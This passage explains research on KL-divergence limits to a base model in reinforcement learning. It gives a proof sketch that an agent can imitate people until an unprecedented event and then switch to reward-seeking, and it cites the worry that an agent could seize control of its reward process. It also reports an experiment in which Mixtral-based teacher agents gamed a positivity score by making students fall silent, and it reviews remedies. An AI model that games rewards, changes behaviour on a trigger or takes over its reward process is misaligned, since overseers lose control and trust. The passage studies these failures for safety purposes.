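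The proof takes any event E that has never happened and then happens, and goes as follows:

1. For every model ν of the people, there is a double, ν′, that behaves exactly like ν until E happens and from then on follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The program for ν′ is longer than the program for ν by some number of bits Δ, enough to recognise E, calculate the reward and search for a good plan. Its weight is therefore about 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
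3. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions. No record of what the people did, however long, changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the doubles together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
5. Switching to the reward-seeking policy costs the agent at most Δ ln 2 nats for the rest of the run.

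(The theorem as printed divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.) Cohen and Hutter's safety proof also used a model that changes its behavior once E happens, but there the extra model made the agent cautious, while here it lets the agent seek reward with little divergence from the baseline model.

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most 693 nats of divergence. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.0007 nats per action, so a limit on the average divergence would hardly restrict the agent. It doesn't have to cause E. It can imitate the people, which adds no divergence, until something unprecedented happens, and then switch.

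More training data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event "it is now step T" is new at every T, and some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a new event can be simple even when T is very large.

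The theorem is worrying only if earning nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since a capable agent could earn the most by taking control of the process that issues its rewards.

### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument on the base version of the language model Mixtral. In each episode, an agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The KL limit used Mixtral itself as the reference.

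The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once an agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The team therefore built the limit into the agent's network as a total budget for the episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

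The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so repeated empty replies bring a steady reward. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty lines, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, they also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more rewards into the episode.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

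| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the episode without raising the budget halved the average divergence per token. Silence did not become rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

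The experiment shows clearly that a single divergence from the baseline can have a lasting effect on an agent's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that imperfect imitation was the cause. Even with perfect imitation, a limit of 10 nats would allow any behavior that people show once in 22,000 conversations. So the argument requires that teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence less often than that. Cohen and colleagues find this plausible, but they did not measure it.

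The paper lists other caveats. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the ideal imitator in the theorem is unrealistic. Silence is a simple strategy, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking policies are simple in general. The paper also describes both the base model and the training as too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

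### Evidence on the other side

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes a trend in the opposite direction. Game-playing programs of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score, but language models seem to do so much less. One possible reason is that training methods now favor small changes in the probabilities of actions. A model that has learned to carry people out of a burning building by the front door is unlikely to blow the building up, even if it expects a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

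The author describes this as an impression, not a measurement, and allows that scale or the imitation of humans might explain the trend instead. Some methods in the post limit each update only relative to the latest policy, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. A reader objects that the penalty works sentence by sentence, which keeps the text natural but still lets a model write fluent paragraphs that end in a decision to cheat.

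*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which trains robots from imperfect human corrections, limits the divergence from a model of the human's policy separately in every state. If both policies are bell-shaped distributions and the robot's has a fixed spread, this limits the distance between their average actions. A limit in every state would stop an agent from saving up its budget for one abrupt switch, as the silent teachers did, but it would still rely on a model of the human.

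*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty meant to preserve a model's abilities. The penalty is a KL divergence that compares only the correct answers of the reference and the trained model, with the reference first. It is large when the trained model stops giving the reference's correct answers, and small when the trained model adds new kinds of correct answer. If half of the trained model's correct answers were of a kind that the reference never gives, and the rest kept their old proportions, the penalty would be ln 2, or about 0.69. With the order reversed, it would be infinite. Wrong answers don't affect the penalty, so it can't serve as a limit on bad behavior.

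### Staying close to the lowest estimate

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the querying imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. This probability never exceeds the mentor's as long as the true mentor is among those models. The reference's probability is in the denominator of the KL formula, so lowering it increases the divergence. Any policy within b nats of the querying imitator is therefore also within b nats of the mentor (Theorem 4).

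The three mentor-models of the clinic's querying imitator, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, illustrate the difference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and gives N with a probability of 0.1%, because the model with 5% weight gives it to 2% of patients. The lowest probability that any of the three models assigns to N is zero. The table shows the loss per patient, in nats, of three simple policies.

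| Policy | Measured from the Bayesian average | Measured from the lowest probabilities | Measured from the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| U for everybody | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| A for everybody | 2.08 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| N for everybody | 6.91 | Infinite | Infinite |

The drawback is that the agent can't always act. The lowest probabilities here add up to 0.9, so even the policy closest to them uses up 0.11 nats of the budget per patient. If the models went on disagreeing this much, a budget of 10 nats would run out after about 95 patients, even though the agent had done nothing unusual. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose and, ideally, ask the mentor.

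The agent also can't depart far from what people do. The remedy offers what the paper calls "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but no way to reach the best possible performance. Readers of a forum post about the work of Cohen and colleagues disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that a designer who can judge which rewards make sense in a new situation can probably also judge which behavior is normal there. Another replied that rewards apply to new situations better than behavior does. Someone might gladly reward a cure for malaria that involved steps no person would have thought of.

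Theorem 4 also does not protect against the mentor's own rare mistakes. If the clinician picks up the wrong vial once in a million times, 14 nats are enough to make that mistake certain for one patient.

Any practical version would have to approximate the querying imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might represent the set of plausible mentors, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.
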